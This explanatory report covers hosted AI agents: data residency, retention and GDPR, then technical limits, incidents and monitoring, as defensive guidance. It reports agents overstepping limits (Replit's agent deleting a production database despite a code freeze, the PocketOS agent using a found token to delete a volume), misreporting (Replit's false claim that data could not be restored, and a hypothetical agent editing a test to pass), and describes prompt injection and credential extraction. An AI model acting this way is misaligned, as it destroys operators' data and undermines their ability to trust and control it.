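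In a further test, the agent again completed all twelve longer tasks in both places. The router version summarised expenses in 24 seconds, compared with 28 for the cloud version, but took 37 seconds to check inventories, compared with 31. The model chose its own steps each time, so the two versions didn't always do the same work.

These experiments are weak evidence about real networks because everything except the model ran on one PC. The "router" was a virtual machine and the "cloud" was a container, with no distance or competing traffic between them. But in the first experiment, the harness (the agent's own program) used less than 0.15 seconds of processor time in a task that lasted more than 20 seconds, so almost any computer could run it. This suggests that an operator should choose a location for its tools and data rather than for the speed of the loop.

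The paper's other measurements support this. Computing a digital fingerprint of a 16-megabyte file took a median of 0.33 seconds on the machine that held the file and 0.98 seconds in the cloud, which had to fetch the file first. With a one-kilobyte file, the cloud was faster by about a hundredth of a second. However, the cloud fetched the file again for every task, so an agent that copies a repository once and then works on the copy for an hour would lose much less time.

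## Where do the data go when an agent is hosted?

A European company choosing an AI provider usually asks whether its data will stay in Europe. For a hosted agent, this is four questions. Where does the model run? Where does the provider store session logs, files and other data? How long does it keep them? What happens to data the agent sends to other services, such as a search engine or a ticketing system?

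Data residency is a guarantee that a provider will store or process data in a particular country or region. It can cover inference, storage or both, but it doesn't limit how long the provider keeps the data or apply to other services the agent uses. A provider that runs its model in Frankfurt could accurately advertise European inference even if it kept every transcript in Virginia for ten years.

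### Why an agent collects more than a chatbot

People who use a chatbot mostly choose what to paste into it, but an agent retrieves data itself. When someone asks an agent whether the policy covers claim 4471, the claim number is the most personal detail in the request. The agent then opens the claim file, which may contain a home address, bank details and a doctor's letter. Whatever it reads goes into the next prompt, so Vonk describes what leaves the company as the agent's entire working memory, not just the question.

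The agent also sends the same text many times, because each prompt repeats the conversation so far. A letter the agent reads in step 3 of a 20-step task will be in the next 17 prompts, unless the harness drops or summarises it sooner. If the provider can choose a location for each request, those prompts could go to several countries.

Chatbots often keep histories, but a hosted agent can hardly work without its log. It often also keeps files and a memory that lasts across sessions. In Anthropic's agent products, a session transcript contains the user's prompts, the model's responses, and the tool calls with their results. If an agent opens a doctor's letter to find one date, the letter therefore ends up in the log.

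### Anthropic's settings for location

Anthropic's *Data residency* describes two independent settings. The inference geography determines where the model runs. The workspace geography, set for each subdivision of a customer's account, determines where Anthropic stores data and does other processing, such as running code. In late November 2026, a customer could set the inference geography only to "us" or "global", and the workspace geography only to "us". With "global", the default, Anthropic may run a request in any country where it has capacity.

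A European customer who bought from Anthropic directly could therefore keep neither inference nor storage in Europe. It could restrict inference to the United States, for 1.1 times the standard token price. In Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session, this would raise the token cost from 62.5 cents to 68.75 cents, and the total by about 9%, because the surcharge does not apply to runtime. The customer might pay this because a privacy assessment is easier to write for one known country than for an open list of countries.

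An agent's configuration can pin it to a region. *Data residency*, a guide for developers (Avilla, 2026), explains that Anthropic's service checks this pin when someone saves the agent, when a session starts and on every later turn. If an administrator later forbids the pinned region, the service refuses the next turn of a running session.

A developer can easily remove the region pin by accident, because an update replaces the agent's whole model configuration. If the developer switches to a newer model and forgets to restate the region, the agent follows the workspace's default, which may be "global". An administrator can guard against this by restricting the whole workspace to US inference. As Avilla notes, the pin affects only where the model processes tokens. Other settings determine what the agent can read and where Anthropic stores the results.

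### How long the data last

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company by default doesn't keep the prompt or the reply of an ordinary request to most Claude models, although it requires 30 days' retention for the strongest ones. Managed Agents transcripts, by contrast, stay on Anthropic's servers until the customer deletes them, and the customer must separately delete any files it uploaded.

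Companies with strict privacy rules often negotiate zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. The term does not cover the hosted version of Managed Agents, because the service has to store a session to be able to resume it. Companies with the term may still be able to use the service, since Anthropic tells customers under the older form of the arrangement not to rely on its interface to block ineligible features. A developer at such a company could start a session and leave behind a transcript that nobody knows to delete.

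Small technical changes can have the same effect. Anthropic's code execution tool keeps data from its containers for up to 30 days, so it doesn't qualify for zero data retention. Newer versions of the web search and web fetch tools filter their results by running code, so they don't qualify either unless the developer turns the filtering off. A team that updates a tool to get better search results may not realise that it has also changed how long its data are kept.

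A retention period for chats does not necessarily apply to agents either. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can choose how long Anthropic keeps their chats and projects, with a minimum of 30 days, but this setting does not cover Managed Agents or any other feature that runs Claude Code in the cloud. Regardless of the contract, Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag a session, or longer if the law requires it.

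Running the agent locally doesn't always shorten these retention periods. Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organisation read its employees' sessions for legal or security purposes. Transcripts of sessions on users' own machines stay available through the API for six years by default, though an organisation can set its own period. The API doesn't capture sessions under zero data retention. Transcripts of the cloud sessions it covers have no default time limit.

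When one company runs the agent and another supplies the model, each may retain different data. In *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer asks how long the company keeps agent sessions. According to the reply, Cursor's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI prevent those companies from storing the prompts and code it sends them, but Cursor itself stores session transcripts and snapshots of the virtual machines because its cloud agents can't work without them. A buyer who sees "zero data retention" in a sales document needs to find out which company it applies to.

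### What a self-hosted sandbox keeps at home

When Anthropic introduced self-hosted sandboxes, it said that files and repositories "don't leave" the customer's perimeter. The files themselves stay there, but the text that the agent reads from them does leave, because Anthropic still receives the tool inputs and outputs, as it did in the billing repair. For example, if a command prints a table of customers, Anthropic receives the whole table.

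| Data | Location with a self-hosted sandbox |
|---|---|
| Files that the agent never opens | Customer |
| Text that the agent reads or a command prints | Customer, then Anthropic for inference |
| Session transcript | Anthropic |
| Memory that lasts between sessions | Anthropic, with a working copy at the customer |
| Packaged instructions (skills) | Anthropic, with a working copy at the customer |

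Self-hosting can create additional copies of data. Anthropic's *Security model* explains that memory stores, including their version history, remain on Anthropic's servers. The worker on the customer's machine deletes its own copy when a session ends, but the copy remains if the worker crashes. Conversation content and tool outputs also pass through the worker and remain in the customer's environment. Anthropic can't delete the data held there, so the customer needs its own clean-up routine.

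Cursor's version has the same limits. Pertschuk acknowledges that the tool outputs Cursor receives may contain code, and that Cursor may store transcripts. Customers who use an older setting called Legacy Privacy Mode, which prevents Cursor from storing any transcripts or chat history, can't use self-hosted agents. A customer who learned this in *Self-hosted agents and Legacy Privacy mode compatibility* had expected the opposite, since the agent would run on the company's own infrastructure.

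To keep the transcript on its own servers, a customer must also run the harness there. In the fully self-hosted version of Managed Agents, where the customer hosts both, a zero-retention contract with Anthropic covers the model requests like any others. According to Vonk, requests that go directly to Anthropic still carry three identifiers, for the session, the agent and the environment. They contain no names or content, but each encodes when the customer's server created it, and the customer can't turn them off. The server doesn't send them if the requests go through another provider.

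### European options from other companies

A promise about where a model processes data may not cover the agent service built on it. KIberblick's *EU-Region für Claude* (2026) reports that customers can get a European region for Claude by buying it through Amazon's cloud, AWS, but they can buy it there in two ways. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon handles the data and sets its own regional terms. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the data under the same retention policy as in its own service. Anthropic's agent service, Managed Agents, is available on Claude Platform on AWS, but Anthropic doesn't list it for Bedrock, so a company can have the model in Europe without having the agent service there.

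To get both through Amazon, a company has to run the harness another way. It could use the fully self-hosted version of Managed Agents and send the model requests to Bedrock, or it could use AgentCore, Amazon's own service for running agents, which opened in Frankfurt, Dublin and other places in October 2025. In either case it has to choose a European option for inference, since Bedrock also offers global ones.

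For office work, Microsoft commits through its EU Data Boundary to storing and processing business customers' data within the EU and the neighbouring EFTA countries. Quickenden (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Brings Claude Inside the EU Data Boundary before NYE!*, reports that Claude's processing in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, including the Copilot Cowork agent, will move inside the boundary by the end of 2026. According to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), Microsoft will also enable the Claude models by default on 9 December, unless an administrator has disabled the setting.

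The regional promise here explicitly covers an agent, which is what a buyer should look for, but it applies to Copilot. A company that builds its own agent with Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for developers, has Anthropic as its data processor and needs to check the terms for that service separately.

At Google, too, Managed Agents is available only in the version of the Claude service that Anthropic manages. Google also sells its own agents. Google Cloud's *Conversation history*, which documents one of them, describes two places where conversation data can go. Customers can keep analytics, audio recordings and logs in their own Google Cloud storage. Google also keeps redacted transcripts and performance data in storage that customers can't access. A company that puts its own storage in a European region would still need to know where Google stores those transcripts and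 performance data.

OpenAI began offering European data residency to business customers in February 2025. A buyer has to check that the offer covers the agent product, because an agent that copies a repository into a container stores much more than a single model request does. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's test of a system that checks related requests for patterns of misuse. Customers can keep their data on their own infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys that the customer controls. In both cases OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety signal. This would help a company that objects to its provider holding readable logs, but the model still has to process each prompt in readable form, wherever it runs.

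Mistral, a French company, is the simplest choice for keeping data in Europe. In 2025 it hosted customers' data in the EU by default, and in May of that year it launched its own service for building agents, so the model, harness and storage can all be in Europe under one contract. An agent that searches the web or calls an American ticketing system still sends data out through those tools.

### What the GDPR requires

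The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whenever an agent handles information about identifiable people. An organization's duties depend on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how the data are processed, or a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. An insurer that uses an agent to assess claims is normally the controller, and the company that hosts the agent is its processor. If that company used the data for its own purposes, such as training models, it would become a controller for that use. Anthropic commits not to train on retained data without the customer's express permission.

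The insurer needs a contract that binds the processor to the insurer's instructions, requires the insurer's authorisation for any subcontractors, and provides for the return or deletion of the data when the service ends. Which company signs this contract depends on how the insurer buys the model. For Claude, Amazon signs for Bedrock and Google signs for the Google-managed service, but Anthropic signs for Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry. If the insurer buys an agent from a company like Cursor, that company is the processor and the model company is usually its subcontractor. A separate company providing the sandbox would be another subcontractor.

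The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A transfer needs a legal basis, such as a decision by the European Commission that the other country protects data adequately, or standard contract clauses. Sending prompts containing personal data to a model in the US counts as a transfer, even if the provider deletes them immediately. Giving a company's American staff access to a server in Frankfurt can also count. The legal basis for EU–US transfers is contested, and US law can apply to data that American companies hold in Europe.

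An EU region makes transfers easier to avoid, but the insurer still needs a lawful purpose, a contract, security measures and a deletion plan. KIberblick argues that the tax code gives a German company a stronger reason than the GDPR to want a European region, because the code restricts where businesses may keep electronic books and records. An agent that works on invoices could create such records without anyone planning it.

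Data minimisation is harder for an agent than for a form. Companies may process only the personal data necessary for their purpose, but an agent often finds out what it needs by reading widely. How much personal data the model receives therefore depends largely on the design of the agent's tools. If the agent needs to know whether a policy was in force on a certain date, a tool can return "yes" or "no" instead of the customer's whole file. The filtering has to happen before the result reaches the harness, because after that the data are in the prompt and the log. Google offers redaction before storage, which protects the stored transcript, but by then the model may already have read the full text.

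The law also requires companies to delete personal data when they no longer need them, and gives people a right to request erasure in many cases. With agents, the hard part is finding all the copies. Anthropic's *Data lifecycle* shows this for Claude Tag, an agent that works in the messaging service Slack. Deleting a Slack message doesn't remove it from a transcript that already includes it, and no setting deletes the transcript of a single thread. Customers on the Enterprise plan can have inactive sessions deleted automatically after 30 days or more, but the deletion can take up to 30 more days, and copies can remain in backups for a limited period after that. These automatic deletions don't appear in the audit log, so a company that has to prove a deletion would need other evidence.

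### The copies of one insurance claim

Suppose an Austrian insurer builds a claims agent on the fully hosted version of Managed Agents, using a model without compulsory retention. A customer's kitchen has flooded, and she slipped and broke her wrist. When her claim comes in, the insurer's software starts a session and uploads a scan of the plumber's invoice. The agent fetches the claim file through a tunnel to the insurer's database, reads the hospital's letter, looks up typical repair prices on the web and drafts a reply. It posts a summary to the claims team in Slack and saves a note to its memory.

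| Copy | Location | Lifetime | Change with a self-hosted sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim file | Insurer, Austria | Insurer's own retention schedule | None |
| Prompts during inference | Any country where Anthropic has capacity, or the US if pinned | By default, Anthropic doesn't keep them after replying | None |
| Session transcript, including the text of the hospital's letter | Anthropic, US | Until the insurer deletes the session | None |
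| Scan of the invoice | Anthropic, US | Until the insurer deletes the file or it reaches a set expiry date | Moves to the insurer |
| Draft reply and other files in the sandbox | Anthropic, US | With the session, until the insurer deletes it | Moves to the insurer |
| Note in memory, with earlier versions | Anthropic, US | Until the insurer deletes it | Adds a working copy at the insurer |
| Summary in Slack | Slack | The insurer's Slack settings | None |
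| Search terms and requested web addresses | Search company and websites | Their own policies | None |

The insurer entered one record in one database, and the agent has spread parts of it to at least three other companies. The hospital's letter is the most sensitive item, since the GDPR gives health data extra protection. A self-hosted sandbox would keep the invoice and the draft reply on the insurer's own servers, but the letter's text would still be in a transcript in the US. If the letter is the insurer's main concern, a tool that extracts the date and type of injury before the agent sees the file would help more.

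If the customer asks the insurer a year later to erase her data, the insurer may have to keep the claim file for legal reasons, but it would need a separate justification for keeping a full transcript at Anthropic. To delete the other copies, it has to find and delete the session in which the agent handled her claim, delete the uploaded file, search the agent's memory for notes about her, and remove the Slack message. It probably can't retract the search terms. If the agent worked through fifty claims in a single session, deleting the transcript would also delete the record of how it handled the other forty-nine.

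Most of this is easier to arrange before launch. The insurer could run each claim in its own session, record the session ID in the claim file, and schedule a job to delete the session and its files once the claim is closed and any appeal period has ended. It could also instruct the agent to keep customers' details out of memory and web searches, and check samples to see whether the agent complies.

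If the insurer wants to keep the transcript in Austria too, it can ask for access to the private beta of the fully self-hosted version and send the model requests to an Amazon region in Europe. The transcript, files and memory would then be on the insurer's own servers, but the prompts would go to Amazon, and the Slack summary and search terms would still go to other companies. The insurer would also be responsible for every deletion, because the self-hosted server never deletes sessions based on their age.

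## How can a hosted agent's actions be limited?

An agent will usually follow an instruction that its operator writes in the prompt, such as "never delete customer records", but the model may misjudge what the instruction covers or lose track of it during a long task. The agent may also follow instructions that someone has planted in a web page, email or file it reads, an attack called prompt injection. Anthropic warns in its guide to hosted sandboxes that "Model behavior is not a security control". A dependable limit has to be enforced by software outside the model, so that it holds whatever the model outputs.

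Hosted services offer several limits of this kind. Each prevents some types of damage and does nothing about others.

### An identity of its own

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's login. The agent can then do everything the employee can, and the systems it uses record its actions under the employee's name. A safer way is to create a separate account for the agent with only the permissions its task needs. In the billing repair, the agent needs to read one repository, propose changes to it and query a test database. It doesn't need to approve its own changes or write to the live billing data.

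Narrow permissions limit the damage even if an attacker controls the agent completely, but they don't stop the agent from misusing the access it has. For example, an agent allowed to issue refunds can send them to the wrong people.

Agents that serve many people need extra care because they can have more access than the people using them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company assistant whose account can read all of the company's source code. An employee without access to a repository can ask the assistant to fetch it. One remedy is on-behalf-of authentication, in which the agent uses a token that carries only the rights of the person asking. This requires more infrastructure, and it doesn't help when an agent starts on a schedule, because there is no requester whose rights the token could carry.

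### Credentials the agent never holds

If an agent holds a password or access token, someone may trick the agent into revealing it. In Anthropic's early one-container design, an attacker could steal tokens just by persuading the model to read its own environment, then use them to start new sessions without any restrictions. Anthropic considered giving the tokens narrower permissions, but this would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model can't do with a limited token.

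It moved the credentials out of the sandbox instead. The customer stores them in a vault. When the agent calls a tool on an MCP server, the call goes through a proxy, which adds the right credential from the vault and forwards the call. Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the credential. For a git repository, the service uses the access token while setting up the sandbox, and the agent can then download and submit code without handling the token.

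Each MCP credential works with only one server address, according to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, so the proxy won't send a Slack token anywhere else. If the customer deletes a credential, running sessions lose it without a restart, but only after the service's next periodic check. However, anyone with an API key for a workspace can start a session that uses any vault in it, so a company that keeps test and live agents in the same workspace lets its testers use the live credentials.

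A vault prevents the theft of credentials but not their misuse. If the agent sends the ticketing system a request to delete a project, the proxy adds the credential and the system deletes the project.

### Containers, virtual machines and dedicated machines

Containers on the same server share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A small virtual machine has its own kernel, which puts another barrier between the agent's code and the server. Anthropic's sandboxes are containers, while Cursor's are virtual machines. A dedicated machine shares no hardware with other customers. More strongly isolated environments generally cost more and take longer to start. Flaws in isolation software have occasionally let code escape, so an operator that runs untrusted code has reason to pay for a stronger barrier.

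Isolation protects the server, other customers and other sessions. If the agent deletes every file in its sandbox, the operator loses at most that session's work.

However, the agent may be able to start programs outside the sandbox. Goel gives the example of a sandboxed agent that can trigger the company's deployment pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases new code. The pipeline runs on other machines and holds the credentials for the live service. If the agent writes a harmful script and triggers the pipeline, the script runs with those credentials, even though the sandbox has worked as designed.

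### Permitted network destinations

In Managed Agents, an operator can choose limited networking, which lets the sandbox connect only to listed hosts. An empty list blocks all hosts. With unrestricted networking, the sandbox can reach almost the whole internet, so any file or password inside it can be sent out. The agent can also post data and submit forms on other websites, and it may try another route after a site blocks it.

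The list controls where traffic goes but not what it contains. The setting for installing software packages adds 36 public hosts to the operator's own list, including GitHub and GitLab, where people can publish files as well as download them. An environment that installs extra packages can't use limited networking without this setting. An operator with sensitive data in the sandbox may therefore prefer to leave the setting off and use only the languages and tools that Anthropic preinstalls.

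The web search and web fetch tools run on Anthropic's servers, not in the sandbox. Limited networking applies the operator's list to them too, but only in Anthropic's own sandboxes. Even if a company with a self-hosted sandbox blocks all internet traffic at its firewall, the agent could still fetch web pages through Anthropic. To prevent this, the company has to restrict the domains in the tools' own settings.

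The firm Pluto Security tried to get around the network limits in Managed Agents and failed, although it notes that agents may be able to reach some Anthropic hosts that are not on the operator's list of allowed hosts. Operators can also have another company enforce the limits. Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which Anthropic runs the harness, while Cloudflare runs the sandbox and controls its outgoing traffic.

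### Caps on time and spending

A confused agent can repeat a failing step for hours. Operators can limit the cost with a session budget, described in Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*. The service tracks the session's cost at list prices and, once it reaches the cap, pauses each line of work before its next request to the model. A request already under way can finish, so the final cost may slightly exceed the cap. Operators can add a budget only when they create the session.

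The budget also loosely limits time. Runtime counts towards it at $0.08 an hour, so a $2 budget allows at most 25 hours of work, and far less once the model's tokens are included. To enforce a strict limit, such as 30 minutes, the operator's own software can interrupt the session.

Local agents can have spending caps too. Docker's tool for running agents offers budgets, and in Docker's example, a run with a $0.0300 limit stopped at $0.0312.

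Caps prevent large bills, but an agent can do great damage for very little money. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that a developer who ran Claude Code on their own computer allegedly lost 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At Anthropic's hosted rate, 103 seconds of runtime would cost about a quarter of a cent.

### Approval before an action

Operators can also require a person to approve certain actions. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three settings for each tool:

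- `always_allow` runs every call immediately. This is the default for the built-in tools, including the command line.
- `always_ask` pauses the session until someone approves or rejects the call. This is the default for tools on MCP servers.
- `auto` has Anthropic's server evaluate each call. It runs calls that it finds safe, blocks those that it finds high-risk and asks a person about the rest. The operator can't override a block.

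Letting an agent run commands without approval is reasonable in a sealed sandbox with nothing valuable inside. It is much riskier if the sandbox has unrestricted network access or contains secrets.

Under `auto`, the server considers requests in the user's messages but ignores those in web pages and tool results, which helps against prompt injection. But a company that runs a public support agent may pass its customers' messages to the agent as user messages. The server then treats a customer's request as the company's own and may approve a call because of it. Anthropic advises such companies to use `always_ask` for any tool that they wouldn't let a customer use unchecked.

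None of these settings apply to custom tools, which run in the operator's own software and need their own checks. Approvals also take time. A session waits indefinitely for an answer, so an agent that asks for approval at two in the morning may do nothing until the office opens. If it asks too often, people get used to clicking "allow", which Goel calls approval fatigue. Approvals therefore work best for a few actions that are rare and hard to undo.

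### Stopping a run

An operator can interrupt a hosted agent at any time, but the agent doesn't always stop immediately. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the model stops writing as soon as the interrupt reaches it, but this can take longer while tools are running. Interrupting the agent also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending an email.

An interrupt doesn't end an agent's open workflow runs, which are other threads of work that continue alongside the main conversation. Anthropic's *Session operations* advises the operator either to send a message asking the agent to stop its runs or to wait until they finish. The first option works only if the agent follows the instruction, which the operator may doubt in an emergency. The operator also can't quickly take away a tool, because the service accepts that change only when the session is idle and has no open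 runs.

A more reliable emergency measure is to cancel the agent's credentials at the service it is damaging. That service, such as a ticketing system or database, will then refuse the agent's next request, wherever the agent runs. A company with a self-hosted sandbox can also switch off the machine that runs the agent's commands.

### What a local agent inherits

A hosted agent starts with only the access its operator gives it, while a local agent has its user's files, logins and network access unless someone restricts it.

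Almost all the limits above are also possible on a laptop. A developer can run the agent in a container, give it a separate account and cap its budget. Claude Code requires approval before some types of action, and Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains how an organisation can distribute the same rules to all its developers. But someone has to set most of this up, and a developer in a hurry may not. Hosted services provide the container, vault and proxy already set up, which is the best argument that hosting is safer.

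Hosting also adds risks. A stolen API key can let an attacker use every vault in a workspace. Hosted agents often start automatically when an email or bug report arrives, so strangers can send them instructions while nobody is watching. And if an operator misconfigures a hosted agent, every session that uses it has the same error.

Hosting protects the user's own files and logins, but it gives much less protection to the systems the agent has permission to change, as two incidents show.

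### Two deleted databases

Replit runs a service on which people build apps by instructing an agent on its servers. In July 2025, the agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database, which held his app's live data. Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but this was only an instruction to the agent. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but according to Fortune (2025), he recovered it.

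This agent was already hosted, and no sandbox failed. It was doing development work but had write access to the live data. The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as calling the deletion "unacceptable". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. The company also improved its restore function and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

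Replit now documents much stronger limits. The agent can't modify the production database, and for most apps it can read the data through a read-only copy. Changes it makes to the structure of the development database reach production only when the user publishes the app and approves them. The user still has to review these changes carefully, because publishing a renamed column without confirming the rename deletes the column's data. The limits cover only databases that Replit manages. If an app uses a database hosted by another company, the user has to check what the agent can do there.

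The second incident involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses and kept its database at Railway, a cloud host. In April 2026, an agent working on an unrelated problem decided that deleting a storage volume would help. It found a Railway access token on a developer's machine and used it to send a single request to delete the volume, which held PocketOS's production database.

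In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of what went wrong. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens for a single project, but its website didn't make the choice clear, and the easiest route produced a token for the whole account. Anyone who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested through the programming interface took effect immediately. It also made the backups look unavailable. Railway eventually recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported.

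Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface. The delay would have made the PocketOS incident minor if somebody had noticed within two days. It doesn't help if an agent logs in to the database and deletes the records one by one, because the volume itself isn't deleted. Abdelwahab also writes that Railway's MCP server has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong unless every tool in the set is harmless.

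Hosting the agent might have prevented the PocketOS deletion. A new container would not have held a token from a developer's disk unless the token was also in the repository. Even then, a network allowlist that omitted Railway would have blocked the request. But if PocketOS had put the same token in a vault so that a hosted agent could manage its servers, the deletion would have succeeded.

Access also mattered in the most recent case. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's upcoming season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Someone had given the agent access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

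Nobody knows how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells products for controlling agents, so it benefits when people worry about these accidents. A count of cases also can't show whether hosted agents cause fewer accidents than local ones unless we know how much work each kind does.

### An experiment with countermeasures

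Goel, who works at Microsoft, published his analysis of cloud-hosted agents in May 2026. He argues that most of the danger comes from giving agents more authority than their tasks need, even when all the software works correctly. He divides the risks into six overlapping categories:

- **Capability–intent mismatch:** the agent has more powerful tools than its job requires.
- **Ambient authority leakage:** the agent picks up credentials or network access from the environment it runs in.
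- **Indirect secret exposure:** a password appears in a log or error message.
- **State persistence:** a harmful change, such as an altered configuration file, remains after the run ends.
- **Prompt injection:** text that the agent reads overrides its instructions.
- **Composition:** several steps that are harmless separately cause damage together.

Goel tested four of these with a small agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, that could read and write files, run commands, send web requests and start a pipeline. He ran each test ten times without a countermeasure and ten times with one, for 80 runs in total. He counted a run as unsafe if the agent did anything beyond the scope of its task.

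| Risk | Countermeasure | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the command line when file tools were enough | Remove unneeded tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Following instructions planted in a repository | Filter the text the agent reads | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Reading secrets from the environment | Remove the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Running a pipeline script that sends out secrets | Check the script against a policy | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

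The filter was the least effective countermeasure. It also slowed the agent down the most, because the agent kept retrying when it met filtered text. Planted instructions are hard to filter because they look like the ordinary instructions in a repository. The other three countermeasures didn't depend on recognising malicious text. Removing the secrets was bound to work, since an agent can't leak secrets it has no access to. Anthropic's vaults are based on the same reasoning.

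The percentages mean little outside this experiment, because Goel designed the tests to bring out the risks and GPT-5.1 is now an old model. "Unsafe" also covers some harmless behaviour, as no secrets leaked in any of the command-line runs. Ten runs is also a small sample. A countermeasure that failed 26% of the time would still pass ten runs in a row about once in twenty attempts. The countermeasures had little effect on the agent's usefulness. The agent completed its task in every run of three tests, and removing tools in the fourth reduced its successes from seven runs to six.

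### What the large providers offer

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) surveys which controls on AI systems are already on sale. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in detail and Amazon more briefly, using documents from 22 May 2026. Of the 20 controls it examines, 15 are based on technology that at least one large provider already sells. All four companies limit how many requests a customer can make. Anthropic, for example, allows 50 a minute in its lowest tier and 4,000 in its highest. All four also offer ways to restrict which actions an agent can take.

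Anthropic runs a container for every Managed Agents session unless the customer chooses to host it. Ansari is wrong about current products when he writes that only OpenAI provides its own sandbox and the other three leave customers to build one. Anthropic already provided one in May, since the public beta of Managed Agents that opened in April included sandboxed execution, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows*. Ansari's own paper mentions the request limits for Managed Agents and the quotas for Google's code sandboxes. He seems to have based the claim about Anthropic on its older tools for computer use and the command line, for which customers do have to supply the sandbox. A buyer therefore has to check the specific product, because one company may sell agent tools both with and without a sandbox.

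His "off-switch" also differs from the interrupt described above. It covers a provider's power to slow down, suspend or end a customer's access, and to retire old models. This protects the public from a customer who misuses the service, but it doesn't help an operator whose own agent is deleting files.

Ansari also considers who might try to defeat each control. He rates several controls as weak against a skilled attacker who can retrain the model, but notes that those outside the model may still work after retraining. For example, a network list blocks a retrained model just as it blocks the original.

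### One support agent with three sets of permissions

Suppose an online furniture shop with 200,000 customers uses a hosted agent to answer support emails. Anyone can send an email, so the shop has to assume that some will contain instructions meant to manipulate the agent. The worst outcome depends mostly on the agent's permissions.

| Permissions | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| An administrator's login to the live database and payment system, with unrestricted networking and no approvals | The agent deletes all orders, sends every customer's details to a stranger and refunds past purchases until the money runs out |
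| Its own account, which can look up any order, send replies and refund up to €50 without approval, with at most 100 refunds a day | The agent pays out €5,000 a day to fraudsters and emails some customers' addresses to other people |
| Access only to the orders of the customer who wrote, with an employee sending every reply and approving every refund | An employee approves a misleading reply or a fraudulent refund |

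If the agent has the database administrator's login, moving it from an employee's laptop to a server would protect the files on the laptop but not the database, which the agent could delete from either place. Storing the password in a vault would keep it secret, but the agent could still use it to delete the database.

With its own account, the agent can't delete anything, and the shop can calculate its largest possible loss from refunds. If nobody checks over a weekend, that loss is €10,000. The payment system has to enforce the daily limit, because each email starts a new session and a session budget counts only the cost of running the agent. The shop also needs a limit on lookups, because otherwise a series of emails could extract many customers' addresses.

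The third arrangement is the safest, but an employee has to read every reply, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent. The shop could start with it and record which replies employees send unchanged. If they almost never correct answers about delivery dates, the agent could send those by itself, while refunds still need approval.

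## Who can watch what a hosted agent does?

Limits on an agent cover only the dangers its operator thought of. To catch anything else, someone has to watch the agent or read its records, and where the agent runs largely determines who can do that.

When an agent works on a developer's laptop, the developer can watch each command as it runs, while the employer may see nothing. Often, when the agent runs on a server, the user (the person who gives the agent its task) sees only what the application displays, while the operator can open the full session log.

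| Layout | User can see | Operator can see | Provider can see | Who has records an authority could request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully local, with an open-weight model | Everything on the device | Only what it collects from the device | Nothing | User or operator |
| Local agent with remote inference | Everything on the device | What it collects from the device, and the provider's account reports | Prompts and replies, including tool results | User, operator or provider |
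| Hosted harness with a self-hosted sandbox | What the application displays | Session log, and all activity on its own machines | Session log, but no other activity in the sandbox | Operator or provider |
| Fully hosted by the provider | What the application displays | Session log | Session log, and the machines underneath | Operator or provider |
| Whole stack on the operator's own servers | What the application displays | Everything outside the model | Prompts and replies, if it runs the model | Operator, and the provider if it runs the model |

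The table shows what each party could see, but a provider's own rules may forbid its staff from looking. Public authorities can't watch an agent live in any layout. They depend on records that someone has kept, so they can't obtain a prompt that the provider deleted after answering.

Many companies also use agents that come inside another product, such as customer-service software. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software vendor then holds the detailed records for all its clients. Each client gets only a filtered view of its own activity, so a client whose agent starts behaving strangely can't tell whether the same thing is happening to other clients.

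### What a session log records

A session log includes every tool call and its result, so a reviewer of the billing repair could check whether the agent corrected the rounding or just changed the test to make it pass. A reviewer can also compare the log with the agent's final report to find false statements, like the Replit agent's claim that the deleted data couldn't be restored.

The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed also recommended looking for an agent that does far more than its task requires or uses very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. If the agent read the payroll folder while fixing an invoice total, someone should find out why.

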